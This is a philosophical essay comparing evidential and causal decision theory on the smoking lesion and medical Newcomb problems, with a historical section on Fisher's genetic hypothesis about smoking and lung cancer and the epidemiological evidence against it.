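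One answer to Lewis, which Ahmed takes from Horwich, is that an agent can't apply a decision theory without knowing her own beliefs and desires. Schwarz calls this confused. Decision theory requires an agent to choose the act that is best given the beliefs and desires she actually has, and she could do so every time without knowing what they are. The axioms of Jeffrey's version of EDT don't imply that she knows them either.

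Huttegger sides with Horwich because he wants a theory that can guide people, and a calculation can't guide someone who lacks its inputs. To make the requirement less demanding, he borrows Robert Stalnaker's remark that if beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs, and a person needn't be able to put either into words. He also argues that CDT needs idealised agents as much as EDT does, since it asks people to weigh every relevant causal hypothesis, and he thinks it is fair to compare the two theories only in their best versions.

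That may be the fair way to compare the theories, but it leaves Lewis's partly rational smoker without an answer. CDT recommends smoking however little she knows about herself, while EDT's recommendation depends on how well she can read her own desires. If she reads them badly, she may give up a harmless pleasure.

### Refraining for the sake of the news

Ahmed has another argument that requires less self-knowledge. Suppose that EDT recommends refraining. You know that smoking would be worse news than refraining, and that if you refrain, it will be for this reason. If you do refrain, you learn only that you did it because smoking was bad news, which suggests that you are inclined to follow EDT but isn't evidence about whether you have the gene. But then smoking can't be evidence about the gene either, because your present probability of having it is an average of the probabilities given each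 option, and if one equals the average, the other must too. Smoking therefore wasn't bad news, which contradicts the supposition.

For this argument to work, you only need to know what your reason for refraining from a cigarette would be, not how much you want one. *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* makes a similar point about people's reasons for not smoking.

Schwarz says he isn't sure he follows the argument, and he tests it with a case he calls Smoking Lesion 2. In it, the gene causes cancer and, by a separate route, an overwhelming desire to smoke. Carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Other people have at most a weak desire to smoke. You don't have the gene, but you don't know that, and your preferences are the same as in the original story.

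Suppose, with Fred's numbers, that a cigarette is worth 150 to a carrier and 1 to anyone else. A carrier gets at least 50 from smoking, even with cancer, and at most 0 from refraining, so he smokes whether he follows EDT or CDT. Everyone who refrains therefore lacks the gene. If Fred is not a carrier but doesn't know it, and the other non-carriers follow EDT and refrain, he would be certain that he had the gene if he smoked. Under EDT, smoking has a value of −99 and refraining a value of 0, so he should refrain. Under CDT, smoking is still better by 1.

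Schwarz designed the case so that the gene doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning. Carriers smoke because, given what they want, smoking is rational by EDT's own standards. Someone could accept EDT, believe herself perfectly rational, and still expect smoking to be correlated with the gene. The case avoids Ahmed's argument because you don't know whether smoking would be bad news overall. If you were a carrier, the pleasure of smoking would outweigh the cancer.

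This ignorance is strange, though, because an overwhelming desire ought to be the easiest kind to notice. If Fred realized that he ranked refraining above smoking, he would know that he was not a carrier, since no carrier has that ranking, and he could then smoke without worrying. For EDT and CDT to recommend different acts, Schwarz needs Fred to act on his desires without seeing them, even in the result of his own calculation. Schwarz thinks this is possible, and notes that according to many popular psychological theories, unknown desires drive our actions. He is not fully convinced that his case is coherent, but he argues that it needn't be realistic, because EDT has a problem if we can clearly imagine a situation in which it gives bad advice.

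### Can Fred learn his desires by deliberating?

If Fred doesn't know his desires at the start, perhaps he will by the time he decides. Jeffrey held that people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation, not on those they began with. In Eells's version, which Sobel describes, the agent works out which option is better and begins to incline towards it. She treats that inclination as evidence, calculates again, and repeats this until nothing changes. Eells thought that by then her act would no longer be evidence of anything it didn't influence.

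Ahmed suggested something similar, but Schwarz objects that growing confidence about what you will do can't remove the bad news before you decide. Learning that you will smoke is still bad news if you were only fairly confident that you would. It stops being news once you are certain, but by then you have already made up your mind, and the EDT value of refraining is undefined because you give it a probability of zero.

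Brian Skyrms worked out where Eells's kind of deliberation would lead, and the result was awkward for Eells. Skyrms assumed that a deliberator becomes more likely to choose whichever option currently looks better, and that the act provides less evidence as she approaches certainty about what she will do. He used Newcomb's problem as his example, but the same model applies to Fred. Suppose Fred starts undecided, and his chance of having the gene is 18 percentage points higher given smoking than given refraining. Refraining looks better, so he moves towards it, and the gap shrinks. When the gap is down to one point, the options look equally good and he stops. If he moved any closer to refraining, smoking would look better and he would move back. He is stuck, nearly sure that he will refrain but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". He would end up smoking only if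 he began almost certain that he would smoke.

Eells answered that people also feel an urgency to decide, which drives them out of such states. Huttegger objects that this urgency isn't part of the preferences that EDT is about. He changes Skyrms's other assumption instead. He argues that deliberation can reveal a person's attitudes even while she remains undecided. So he lets the probability of the gene given smoking and the probability of the gene given refraining move towards each other as long as they differ, and stay equal once they meet. He calls this the independence dynamics.

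In Huttegger's model, Fred also moves towards refraining at first. But the gap continues to close when the options look equally good, so he doesn't get stuck there. Once the gap is under one point, smoking looks better, and he ends up certain that he will smoke. Huttegger sees no reason why a rational person should stop thinking just because two options look equally good, if she could still find out something relevant. The gap needn't close completely, provided it becomes small enough for smoking to look better.

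Schwarz's objection doesn't defeat this model, because Huttegger's deliberator learns about her attitudes as well as her act. Huttegger agrees that learning only about the act would not be enough, because the two probabilities would then stay fixed and a follower of EDT would nearly always take one box in Newcomb's problem. The model's weak point is the independence dynamics, which is an assumption about what thinking achieves. If Fred thinks hard about cigarettes and discovers nothing about himself, he has no grounds for closing the gap between the two probabilities.

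Huttegger admits that the gap won't always close. His result is meant for people who act with what he calls integrity, meaning that their choices depend only on their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they accept. If someone suspects that hidden influences also affect her choices, deliberation may leave some of the correlation in place. Huttegger thinks she is in an uncomfortable position whichever theory she follows, because she doesn't believe that her reasons fully determine what she does.

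### Problems without a dominant option

Khan accepts Huttegger's result for Newcomb's problem but argues that it doesn't extend to a problem called Death in Damascus. Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already written down the city where he will look for her, and he is very good at predicting where people go. Survival is worth 10 to her, and fleeing costs 1:

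| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Tereza stays | 0 | 10 |
| Tereza flees | 9 | −1 |

An ordinary follower of EDT stays, because she expects to die either way and staying saves the fare. A follower of CDT keeps changing her mind, because as soon as she leans towards one city, the other looks safer. On James Joyce's deliberative version of CDT, she should flee with probability 0.474 if Death's predictions are 99 percent reliable.

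Khan asks whether Huttegger's deliberator would reach the same answer. Tereza is indifferent between staying and fleeing when P(Aleppo | staying) + P(Aleppo | fleeing) = 0.9. The simplest way for these probabilities to meet is for each to move to their average, which leaves their sum unchanged. The sum therefore never crosses 0.9, and her starting probabilities determine what she ends up doing. If Death is 99 percent reliable, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99. Their sum is 1, which is above 0.9, so she ends up certain that she will stay. If the sum had been below 0.9, she would have ended up certain that she would flee. She could reach 0.474 only if the speeds of the two processes happened to be exactly right.

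In the smoking problem, the point of indifference depends on the difference between the two probabilities, not on their sum. Fred is indifferent when the difference is 0.01. If deliberation is closing the gap altogether, the difference must pass through 0.01, wherever he starts and whichever path he takes. Khan's result therefore counts against the hope that EDT and CDT will always agree, but it supports Huttegger on medical Newcomb problems.

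Sobel had found a similar limit in 1986. In his Popcorn Problem, you are at the cinema and want popcorn, but you are nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. You also believe that the word POPCORN flashes on the screen, too fast for you to notice, whenever there is some left, and that you will almost certainly go to the lobby if and only if it flashes. Going would therefore be excellent evidence that there is popcorn. Sobel thinks you should clearly stay in your seat, since you are nearly sure there isn't any. But a follower of EDT inclines towards going, takes that inclination as a sign of popcorn, and becomes surer with every round of deliberation. By the end, going may give her no further evidence of popcorn, but only because she is already convinced that there is some.

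So EDT can disagree with CDT even when the act and the state of the world are independent. In medical Newcomb problems, independence is enough to make them agree, because the act is better whether or not you have the gene. Sobel suspected that Eells would have abandoned tickles much earlier if he hadn't concentrated on problems with a dominant option.

### What the medical stories can still prove

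In the usual medical stories, then, EDT and CDT both recommend the act, because presumably the gene works through a desire and the person is aware of it. By Neal's standard, Fred isn't in a proper Newcomb's problem if he feels the desire, because he knows something about himself that changes how well the study's figures fit him. A critic using the smoking lesion against EDT has to add that the smoker can't tell what she wants, or that the gene influences her by some other route. With either addition, it is less obvious that everyone will still agree about what she should do.

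A commenter on *The Smoking Lesion Doesn’t Really Distinguish EDT from CDT* notes that there seems to be no consensus even on whether the smoker can check that she enjoys smoking. Neal quotes José Luis Bermúdez's challenge to describe the problem fully and explain convincingly how a rational person could come to have the probabilities that make EDT and CDT disagree. Smoking Lesion 2 is an attempt to meet this challenge, but it requires a person who is remarkably unaware of her own desires.

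The agreement doesn't show that EDT is the better theory, or that it gives the right advice in Newcomb's problem. Eells and Jeffrey hoped that self-knowledge would lead followers of EDT to take both boxes. Ahmed uses the tickle defence to let Fred smoke, but he still defends taking only the opaque box. He can consistently hold both positions if the predictor has evidence about your choice that you can't get by examining your desires.

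## How similar to you must the people in the study be?

Suppose Fred examines his desires and learns nothing useful from them. He still has the researchers' finding that 20 percent of smokers and 2 percent of non-smokers have the gene. When he calculated that EDT recommends refraining, he treated those percentages as his own probabilities, but they are facts about other people. Whether he may use them this way depends on how closely he resembles those people, and in which respects.

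### From other people's frequency to your own probability

A randomly chosen smoker from the study has a 20 percent chance of carrying the gene, and anyone with the data would give that figure. The probability that Fred carries it if he smokes is easily confused with this figure, but it is a credence, meaning one person's degree of belief, and it should reflect everything Fred knows about himself.

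Ellery Eells drew this distinction in 1981. According to Neal, Eells called beliefs about a randomly selected person Type-A and beliefs about the particular decision-maker Type-B, and only Type-B beliefs matter when someone is choosing. Neal separates an observer's probabilities, which rest on objective information such as past frequencies, from a participant's, which rest on everything she knows.

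Fred's numbers show what it takes to get from one to the other. In his population of 1,000 people, 65 carry the gene, and 50 of those (77 percent) smoke. Of the 935 people without it, 200 (21 percent) smoke. By Bayes' rule:

P(gene | smoking) = P(smoking | gene) × P(gene) ÷ P(smoking) = 0.77 × 0.065 ÷ 0.25 = 0.20

Fred can therefore reach 20 percent by making two assumptions. The first is that, before he considers his choice, he has a 6.5 percent chance of carrying the gene, which is reasonable for someone who hasn't been tested and knows nothing about his family's genes. The second is that he would be 77 percent likely to smoke if he had the gene and 21 percent likely if he didn't. This assumption is much bolder, because Fred has read the study and is thinking hard about one cigarette, and the researchers may never have observed anybody in that position.

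Everyone belongs to many groups at once, and a gene may be common in one and rare in another. A person's reference class is the group whose frequencies she uses as her own probabilities, and the general problem of choosing one is called the reference class problem. Under Rudolf Carnap's requirement of total evidence, she should use all the relevant evidence she has. For a prediction about one individual, this is equivalent to Hans Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest relevant class for which evidence exists.

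The people in the study need to resemble Fred only in relevant respects, which keeps the requirement manageable. Papineau (1985) notes that an explanation of a patient's recovery can leave out hair colour if it made no difference to the patient's chances. Likewise, Fred can ignore his left-handedness unless the gene is linked to smoking differently in left-handed people.

But Fred can't ignore the fact that he has read the study, and nobody has counted carriers among people who enjoy smoking, know about the gene and refrain for that reason. Carnap's requirement rules out using the figures for all non-smokers as if Fred knew nothing more, but it doesn't supply better ones, so he has to estimate them.

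### May a deliberator ignore the statistics?

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, argues that Fred can skip this search, because someone who is still deciding shouldn't take their probabilities from the statistics at all. Price defends a form of EDT, so he can't dismiss the correlation just because smoking doesn't cause cancer. He has to explain why, for someone deciding whether to smoke, choosing to smoke isn't evidence of cancer.

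Price proposes a test that resembles Neal's randomised trial. If a random device decided who smoked, the gene would be equally common among smokers and non-smokers. He thinks a deliberating agent should regard her own act in the same way, as though nothing earlier had settled it. Her probability of having the gene is then the same whichever act she considers, so EDT recommends smoking.

The slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Price borrows the phrase from Wlodek Rabinowicz, who rejects the view and attributes it to Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi. An onlooker who knew Fred's genes could predict that he would probably smoke. Fred can't rely on such a prediction while he is deciding, because he can make it false. Price adapts an argument by Michael Dummett to conclude that a free agent can't take her act to be correlated with anything she could in principle discover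 before she decides, because if she discovered it, she could do the opposite of what the correlation predicted. A genetic test could reveal Fred's gene, so he shouldn't treat his smoking as evidence that he has it.

This conclusion is too quick. Fred could defy a test result, but he hasn't had a test, and a correlation may hold among people who don't know their genes even if all of them could break it once they knew. In the comments on *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, one commenter insisted that he could still take both boxes after learning that he had the one-boxing gene. Another replied that perhaps the gene predicts people's choices only while they don't know whether they have it, and that Omega's predictions might fail in the same way if Omega announced them.

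Price's random device also leaves out Fred's worry that a gene may influence his deliberation. A gene can't influence a coin toss, so treating his choice as random assumes that the gene doesn't influence how he deliberates.

*Egan and Agents* discusses Price's defence of EDT as an alternative to its own, which is more direct. You suppose that you have the gene, then that you don't, and see whether EDT's advice would mislead you. If it would, you replace your two conditional credences with "fictive" ones that are equal. This lets Fred smoke, but only by overriding his evidence, and it leaves open what that evidence was.

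### What has to match

If Fred's choice is evidence about his genes, its strength depends on how often people like him smoke with the gene and without it. He should therefore care about any difference between himself and the subjects that could change the gene's influence on the choice. At least five things should match:

- Their beliefs about the gene. Subjects who thought that cigarettes cause cancer were weighing pleasure against danger. Fred thinks that smoking is harmless, so he faces a different choice, and the gene may affect it more or less strongly.
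- Their knowledge of the study. Fred has a reason to refrain that uninformed subjects lacked, namely that smoking would be bad news about his genes. If this reason sways carriers and non-carriers alike, the gene may be less closely linked to smoking among people who know about it.
- Their desires. Many of the study's non-smokers never wanted a cigarette. The fact that few of them carry the gene tells Fred little about people who want one and go without.
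- Their care in deliberating. A gene that makes people light up on impulse might have no influence on someone who spends an evening thinking about it.
- Their decision rule. A follower of EDT and a follower of CDT may react to the same study in opposite ways, so a figure averaged over both could be wrong for each.

A useful study needs people who are close to Fred but behave differently from one another. In Eells's argument, as *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* presents it, a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, her desires and her deliberation. If so, subjects who matched Fred in all three might all choose the same act, which would leave nobody to compare them with.

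The commenters on Oesterheld's post disagreed about how similar the subjects must be to you. The commenter who was prepared to smoke if the subjects were uninformed said the study had a "simulation-like role". He thought it could stand in for a simulation of him only if the subjects had similar information and made decisions in a similar way.

Another commenter pointed out that the same is true of the original Newcomb's problem. Suppose you discovered that everyone Omega had tested so far chose impulsively, and that Omega was only judging their impulses. This commenter, who would normally take one box, thought you should then take both. Omega's record should only persuade you to take one box if Omega tends to be right whatever decision theory people use.

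A third asked whether his reference class was everybody who takes one box or only the "grudging one-boxers", who would prefer to take both but take one because of EDT. If the grudging ones also tended to have the lucky gene, he would be more inclined to force himself to take one box. If they didn't, he thought, the link between taking one box and winning would not hold for anyone who forced himself. He added that the limiting case would be a reference class of exact copies of yourself, down to the molecule. The same question applies to Fred, who would be a grudging non-smoker.

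In the problem discussed in *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a soda influences which ice cream people choose. A commenter on the paper suggests a stricter standard. If you decide by a particular theory, you should calculate your probabilities only from the choices of people who decide by the same theory, because your use of it screens off everybody else. This standard gives the decision rule due weight, but it would discard most of the data in any real study, and the people who remained might well all choose the same flavour.

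### Telling the subjects about the study

In Oesterheld's repair, the researchers tell their subjects about an earlier study. This involves a lie, because no such study exists when the first subjects take part, but Oesterheld allows it.

This repair deals with the subjects' knowledge of the study and, if they believe what they hear, with their beliefs about the gene. It doesn't make anyone more careful or change anyone's decision rule. It also requires the researchers to announce figures before they have any, and the announcement may change how people behave. If they announce rates of 20 and 2 percent, the rates among the people who hear this may be quite different, and later readers would then learn what people do when they believe false figures.

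Neal has to solve the same problem for a predictor who wants to tell people truthfully how accurate it is. His solution is repeated trial and error:

1. The predictor recruits people from various categories and tells them that it has a certain accuracy, such as 70 percent. This isn't yet true, so it has to fake the evidence, perhaps by bribing others to pose as satisfied past participants.
2. It counts how many people in each category take one box.
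3. It works out whether it could have achieved 70 percent accuracy by using those counts.
4. If it couldn't, it recruits new people, announces a lower figure and counts again.
5. It stops when the accuracy it can achieve matches the accuracy it announced. From then on it can tell people the truth.

Fred's researchers could do much the same. Suppose they tell a first group that 20 percent of smokers and 2 percent of non-smokers have the gene, then find rates of 12 and 5 percent in that group (all these numbers are invented). They tell a second group 12 and 5, and find 11 and 5. They tell a third group 11 and 5, and find the same rates. Someone who reads this last result has been told the same rates as the third group, and so belongs to the same informed population. The gap between smokers and non-smokers has shrunk from 18 points to 6, which is still well above the 1 point at which EDT advises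 Fred to refrain.

Neal describes how the procedure might never reach a useful figure. People who are told that the predictor is 70 percent accurate might behave in a way that makes the predictions only 65 percent accurate, people who are told 65 might bring the figure down to 60, and so on down to 50, which is no better than guessing. He thinks this is unlikely. People who believe that the predictor is less accurate may take both boxes more often, but he sees little reason why they should become harder to predict. That seems right for a predictor who can choose among many categories. But Fred's researchers have only one gene to work with, and they can't look for a better one if its link with smoking disappears among informed people.

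### Neal's typicality condition

Even informed subjects might differ from you in some way that matters. Neal sets out exactly what has to be true for a general figure to apply to you. Let R be the predictor's overall accuracy, which he takes to be the same for people who take one box and people who take both. His condition (k) requires that:

P(prediction correct | you take one box, and all you know) = P(prediction correct | you take both boxes, and all you know) = R

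"All you know" may include that you live in Paris, hated your decision theory course, have a headache, or are leaning towards one box but want to think a little longer. These facts must not affect how likely you think the predictor is to be right about you. Ahmed similarly requires that someone facing Newcomb's problem have no evidence that relevantly distinguishes her from the other people who ever face it.

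Neal observes that (k) is easier to believe when the predictor is nearly perfect. If it is right 90 percent of the time, you can suspect that you belong to an unusual minority it can't predict. It is harder to believe that you are among the one in 10,000 people whom a 99.99 percent accurate predictor gets wrong.

His best illustration of how (k) can fail comes from a game show in *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019), which argues for taking one box. An oracle named Cassandra, who is right 99 percent of the time, interviews the contestants. A working parent takes only the opaque box and wins a million dollars, while philosophy students in the audience scoff. The next contestant is a philosophy student, and Cassandra asked her only whether she was one. She takes both boxes, with her friends' approval, and wins $1,000.

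Neal points out that this student isn't in a proper Newcomb's problem. She knows what Cassandra asked and has just heard what her fellow students think, so before she decides, she can work out that the opaque box is empty and that she would gain nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind.

He then tries to repair the story by supposing that the student has just started philosophy after a career in military intelligence and has no idea what her classmates think. If she considers herself a typical philosophy student, her choice is evidence of how such students choose, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But she may well think that her old job makes her unusual. Cassandra could be right about 99 percent of philosophy students without being any good at predicting former intelligence officers.

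### Not knowing your own category

To see when (k) holds, Neal analyses a predictor that only sorts people into categories. In one example, 80 percent of people belong to a first category, in which 5 percent take one box, and 20 percent belong to a second, in which 55 percent do. If the predictor always predicts the majority choice in each category, it is correct for 73 percent of the people who take one box and 89 percent of those who take both. To make the two rates equal, it must predict one box for everyone in the second category and for a randomly chosen 13.9 percent of the first. It is then correct for 77 percent of the people who take one box and 77 percent of those who take both.

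Suppose that you know all these numbers but not your own category. With no other evidence, you should give yourself an 80 percent chance of being in the first. The probability that the predictor foresaw your choice, given that you take one box, is:

(0.8 × 0.05 × 0.139 + 0.2 × 0.55 × 1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.55) = 0.77

The numerator is the share of all people who take one box and whose choice the predictor foresaw, and the denominator is the share who take one box. You calculate the predictor's accuracy in the same way, so your probability equals it. The same holds if you take both boxes, so (k) is satisfied.

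Neal proves this for any number of categories. The proof assumes that your only evidence about which category you're in is the size of each category, and that your only evidence about your choice is the habits of each category. It also requires your choice and the prediction to be independent within a category, which they are because the predictor randomises without regard to your choice and you can't see the result. You don't need to know the numbers, because the answer is R for every possible set of them.

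If you also learn your category, (k) fails. In the first category, you have a 13.9 percent chance of finding the million whether you take one box or two. In the second, the million is certainly there. Your choice gives you no further evidence about the million, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

Neal finds it implausible that people wouldn't know their category if the predictor sorted them by age, height or birthplace, but quite plausible if it used brain volume or gene variants. In medical Newcomb problems, too, people don't know their category. Fred knows that carriers get cancer and other people don't, but not whether he is a carrier. In Oesterheld's two-boxing gene problem, the person knows that Omega rewards people who lack the gene, but she doesn't know if she has it. Neal's derivation therefore supports using the study's figures in both cases, as long as the person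 knows nothing else relevant.

That is a big proviso, and Neal calls the corresponding assumption in his own model unrealistic. A person who doesn't know which genes she has may still know a lot about how she makes decisions.

### Knowing that you are unusual

Neal next asks what happens when a participant has private knowledge. He supposes that the predictor uses two categories of equal size and has an accuracy of 0.7. The participant also knows that she belongs to one of two further groups that the predictor doesn't know about, such as people who have read Nozick's paper and people who haven't. She knows how large the groups are, but not how people in each combination of category and group tend to choose. Neal therefore starts by treating every rate of one-boxing as equally likely, then rules out the combinations of rates that are incompatible with an accuracy of 0.7.

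| Share of people in her private group | Her probability that the predictor was right | How much likelier the million is if she takes one box |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 0.735 | 47 points |
| 60% | about 0.725 | 45 points |
| 50% | 0.700 | 40 points |
| 40% | about 0.662 | 32 points |
| 20% | about 0.562 | 12 points |

The first two columns are Neal's results, and the third follows from the second. If she thinks the predictor is right with probability 0.562, her chance of getting the million is 56.2 percent with one box and 43.8 percent with both.

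This happens because the predictor's overall record mostly reflects how well its categories work for the majority. Someone in the larger group can expect it to do slightly better than average on people like her. Someone in the smaller group learns less from that record about people like her, so her probability falls towards 0.5, which would be a pure guess. The two probabilities still average to the stated accuracy, since 0.8 × 0.735 + 0.2 × 0.562 is 0.70.

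Being unusual matters only if you know that you are. If the participant can't tell which of the two groups is larger, and nothing else distinguishes them, her probability goes back to 0.7 even if her group is the smaller. But most people have some idea of what makes them odd. Neal imagines someone who thinks her childhood exposure to fringe religious beliefs has left her reasoning differently from other people. Another person might think of an argument for taking both boxes that seems especially clever, and doubt that the predictor could have foreseen it. Neal suggests that the predictor could keep its categories secret, or make them so narrow that some "unusual" traits are common within them.

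These numbers shouldn't be read as estimates for real people, who have opinions about how others choose. Those opinions can matter more than the size of the group. In one of Neal's examples, a participant knows that she is in a category containing 20 percent of people, and she starts with definite views about how people in each category tend to choose. She should give the predictor a 0.769 chance of having been right if she takes one box, but only 0.287 if she takes both.

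### How much similarity does EDT need?

EDT requires little similarity to the people in the study. If taking one box makes the million more than a tenth of a percentage point more likely, that outweighs the extra $1,000. Condition (k) fails for the participant in the 20 percent group, but she should still think the million 12 points more likely if she takes one box. The participant with definite views, whose two probabilities are far apart, should also think it more likely, by about 5.6 points (76.9 percent against 71.3). EDT therefore recommends taking one box to both of them, as it does to a perfectly typical person.

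A similar calculation is possible for Fred. It doesn't come from the literature, but it needs only the figures he already has, with smoking worth 1 and cancer −100. Let L be his credence that the study's association holds for people like him. If it holds, the gene is 18 points more common among those who smoke. If it doesn't, suppose that the gene is equally common among smokers and non-smokers like him. Suppose also that L is the same whichever act he considers. Then the gap he should expect is 18 points multiplied by L, and:

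EDT value of smoking − EDT value of refraining = 1 − 100 × 0.18 × L = 1 − 18L

EDT recommends refraining when 18L exceeds 1, that is, when L is above about 0.056. So it recommends smoking only if Fred is more than 94 percent sure that the association fails for people like him.

Few of the differences listed earlier could make him so sure. Suppose he learns that all the subjects were impulsive and had never heard of the gene. He might reasonably become 90 percent confident that the figures don't apply to a careful reader. L is then 0.1 and smoking scores 0.8 lower than refraining, so according to EDT he should still refrain.

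The threshold is low because cancer is much worse than a missed cigarette. It equals the value of the pleasure divided by the product of the loss and the gap. If smoking were worth 5 to Fred, he would refrain only if L were above 0.28. If it were worth more than 18, he would smoke even if he were certain that the association held for him.

The assumption that L doesn't depend on the act is questionable. If Fred refrains, he will do it grudgingly, which makes him unlike most of the study's non-smokers. Suppose he decides that their 2 percent rate doesn't apply to him, and that his chance of carrying the gene if he refrains is the population's 6.5 percent. The smokers' figure may still apply to him if he smokes. The largest possible gap is then 13.5 points instead of 18, and the threshold rises only to about 0.074.

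EDT is more likely to let Fred smoke if the association might run the other way among people like him. A gene that makes people smoke might also make them anxious about their health, so that carriers who read the study quit more readily than non-carriers who read it. Let M be his credence that, among people like him, the gene is 18 points more common in those who refrain. EDT then recommends refraining only if 18 × (L − M) exceeds 1. If Fred had no idea whether the gene makes informed people more or less likely to smoke, L and M would be equal, and EDT would let him smoke however large they were.

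He isn't quite that ignorant, because the study gives him some reason to expect the familiar direction. Even a weak reason may be enough, since L only has to exceed M by about 0.056. A follower of CDT doesn't need to settle any of this, because neither L nor M affects her choice.

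## Have real people faced such choices?

Fred and his gene are invented, but the theory behind them was once a serious rival to the view that smoking causes lung cancer. R. A. Fisher, a geneticist and the most eminent statistician of his day, championed it. When the *British Medical Journal* called for publicity about the dangers of cigarettes in 1957, Fisher (1957) replied in *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* that nobody had yet excluded two other explanations of the link between smoking and lung cancer. Inflammation in lungs that were about to become cancerous might make people want to smoke, or a person's genotype (her particular set of genes) might lead to both the habit and the disease.

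Fisher had some grounds for thinking that genes affect cancer risk. Strains of mice differ in how often they get each kind of cancer, and people with blood group A are more prone to stomach cancer. But he also needed to show that genes influence who smokes, so he looked at evidence from twins.

### Fisher's twins

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. If genes influence smoking, identical twins should have more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins. *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (Fisher, 1958) reported on pairs of male German twins. Seven weeks later, *Cancer and Smoking* (Fisher, 1958) added data from the London psychiatrist Eliot Slater on a second group, mostly women.

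| Twins | Pairs | Pairs with clearly different smoking habits |
|---|---|---|
| German men, identical | 51 | 12 (24%) |
| German men, fraternal | 31 | 16 (52%) |
| Slater's twins, identical | 53 | 9 (17%) |
| Slater's twins, fraternal | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| Slater's identical twins separated at or near birth | 27 | 4 (15%) |
| Slater's identical twins raised together | 26 | 5 (19%) |

(Fisher's letters give the totals of identical pairs as 31 and 33, but these are misprints, since his own subtotals add up to 51 and 53.)

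A writer in *New Scientist*, under the name "Geminus", had objected that identical twins might copy each other's smoking. Fisher answered with the last two rows of the table, which showed that twins who had grown up apart were as alike in their smoking as twins who had grown up together.

This is decent evidence that genes influence smoking, but it doesn't show that the same genes cause lung cancer, and Fisher had no data on that. He reasonably expected groups with different genes to differ in their cancer rates, but he didn't estimate by how much.

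Fisher also knew that people who gave up smoking got less lung cancer than people who carried on. Most readers would take this as a sign that smoking causes cancer, but Fisher replied that it only restated the original association, and that any theory which explained the association could be expected to explain this too. For instance, a genotype that protects against cancer might also make it easier to stop smoking. On that theory, a smoker who quit would be in Fred's position, because quitting would be evidence that she had the protective genotype but would not lower her risk of lung cancer.

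Another critic, Robert McCurdy, pointed out that genetic differences between smokers and non-smokers could not explain why lung cancer had become so much more common over time. Fisher agreed, but he thought that smoking couldn't explain the increase either, because women had taken up cigarettes in large numbers, yet lung cancer was increasing faster in men. Fisher overlooked the decades that the disease takes to develop, and women's rates rose later. According to *Causation, mediation and explanation*, the rapid rise in lung cancer was effectively enough to refute Fisher's hypothesis.

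### How common would the gene have to be?

In 1959, six American researchers led by Jerome Cornfield found a way to test Fisher's idea without knowing which gene he had in mind. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, argued that smokers' extra risk was too large for a hidden common cause to explain. Poole, in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, sets out the proof. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene accounts for the whole association. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry it and p₀ the share of non-smokers, and let r₁ and r₀ be the risks of cancer with and without the gene. Then:

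smokers' risk ÷ non-smokers' risk = (p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₀) ÷ (p₀r₁ + (1 − p₀)r₀)

If people without the gene sometimes get cancer too, the right-hand side is always smaller than p₁ ÷ p₀, because their cancers reduce the relative difference between the two groups. So if smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, the gene must be more than nine times as common among smokers. Fewer than one non-smoker in nine can then carry it, since otherwise more than 100 percent of smokers would have to.

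Fred's gene barely passes this test. It is ten times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, and smokers' lung cancer rate is also ten times as high. The two ratios can be equal only because almost nobody in Fred's world gets lung cancer without the gene.

Real candidates did much worse. Abraham Lilienfeld, one of Cornfield's co-authors, compared the personalities of smokers and non-smokers. Among neurotic traits, the two groups differed most in their answers to the question "Do you ever feel like smashing things for no good reason?" Eighteen of 903 smokers answered "very often", against 7 of 903 non-smokers. That answer was 2.6 times as common among smokers, but a large study of American men had found about ten times as many lung cancer deaths among smokers as among non-smokers.

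The proof doesn't rule out every possible gene. The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, quoted by Schield, notes that such a confounder could exist, but that it is hard to think of a likely one. Poole adds that Cornfield's group overlooked a second test. To explain smokers' higher risk, the gene must be more common among smokers than non-smokers by more percentage points than the difference in risk. The gap in how common the gene is in the two groups is the same quantity that EDT uses in Fred's case. The second test is useful for heart disease, where the ratio of the death rates was only 1.7 and bad temper passed the first test. Smokers' risk of dying from heart disease during the American study was about 1.3 points higher than non-smokers', but bad temper was only 1.2 points more common among smokers, so it couldn't explain the difference in risk.

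### Twins who smoke differently

Identical twins also allow a more direct test of Fisher's hypothesis. If one twin smokes and the other doesn't, a difference in their health can't be due to their genes. If Fisher was right, smokers should get lung cancer as often as their non-smoking twins.

The first results seemed to favour him. *Cigarette Smoking As a Cause of Lung Cancer and Coronary Heart Disease* (Kaprio and Koskenvuo, 1990) describes early Danish and Swedish studies that found little or no difference in death rates between smokers and their non-smoking twins. But the studies included few such pairs and hadn't followed them for long, and many of the smokers didn't smoke much. Among identical male pairs in Sweden, the smoker averaged only 7.3 cigarettes a day, half as many as in Finland.

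Longer studies had different results. By combining Finnish and Swedish records, Kaprio and Koskenvuo found six identical pairs in which the smoker had died of lung cancer, and none in which the non-smoker had. Among fraternal pairs, the smoker had died of it in 21 and the non-smoker in 2. They also found that the Finnish men who smoked drank slightly more and exercised less than their non-smoking twins, but neither difference could account for the cancers, and the two groups had similar personalities.

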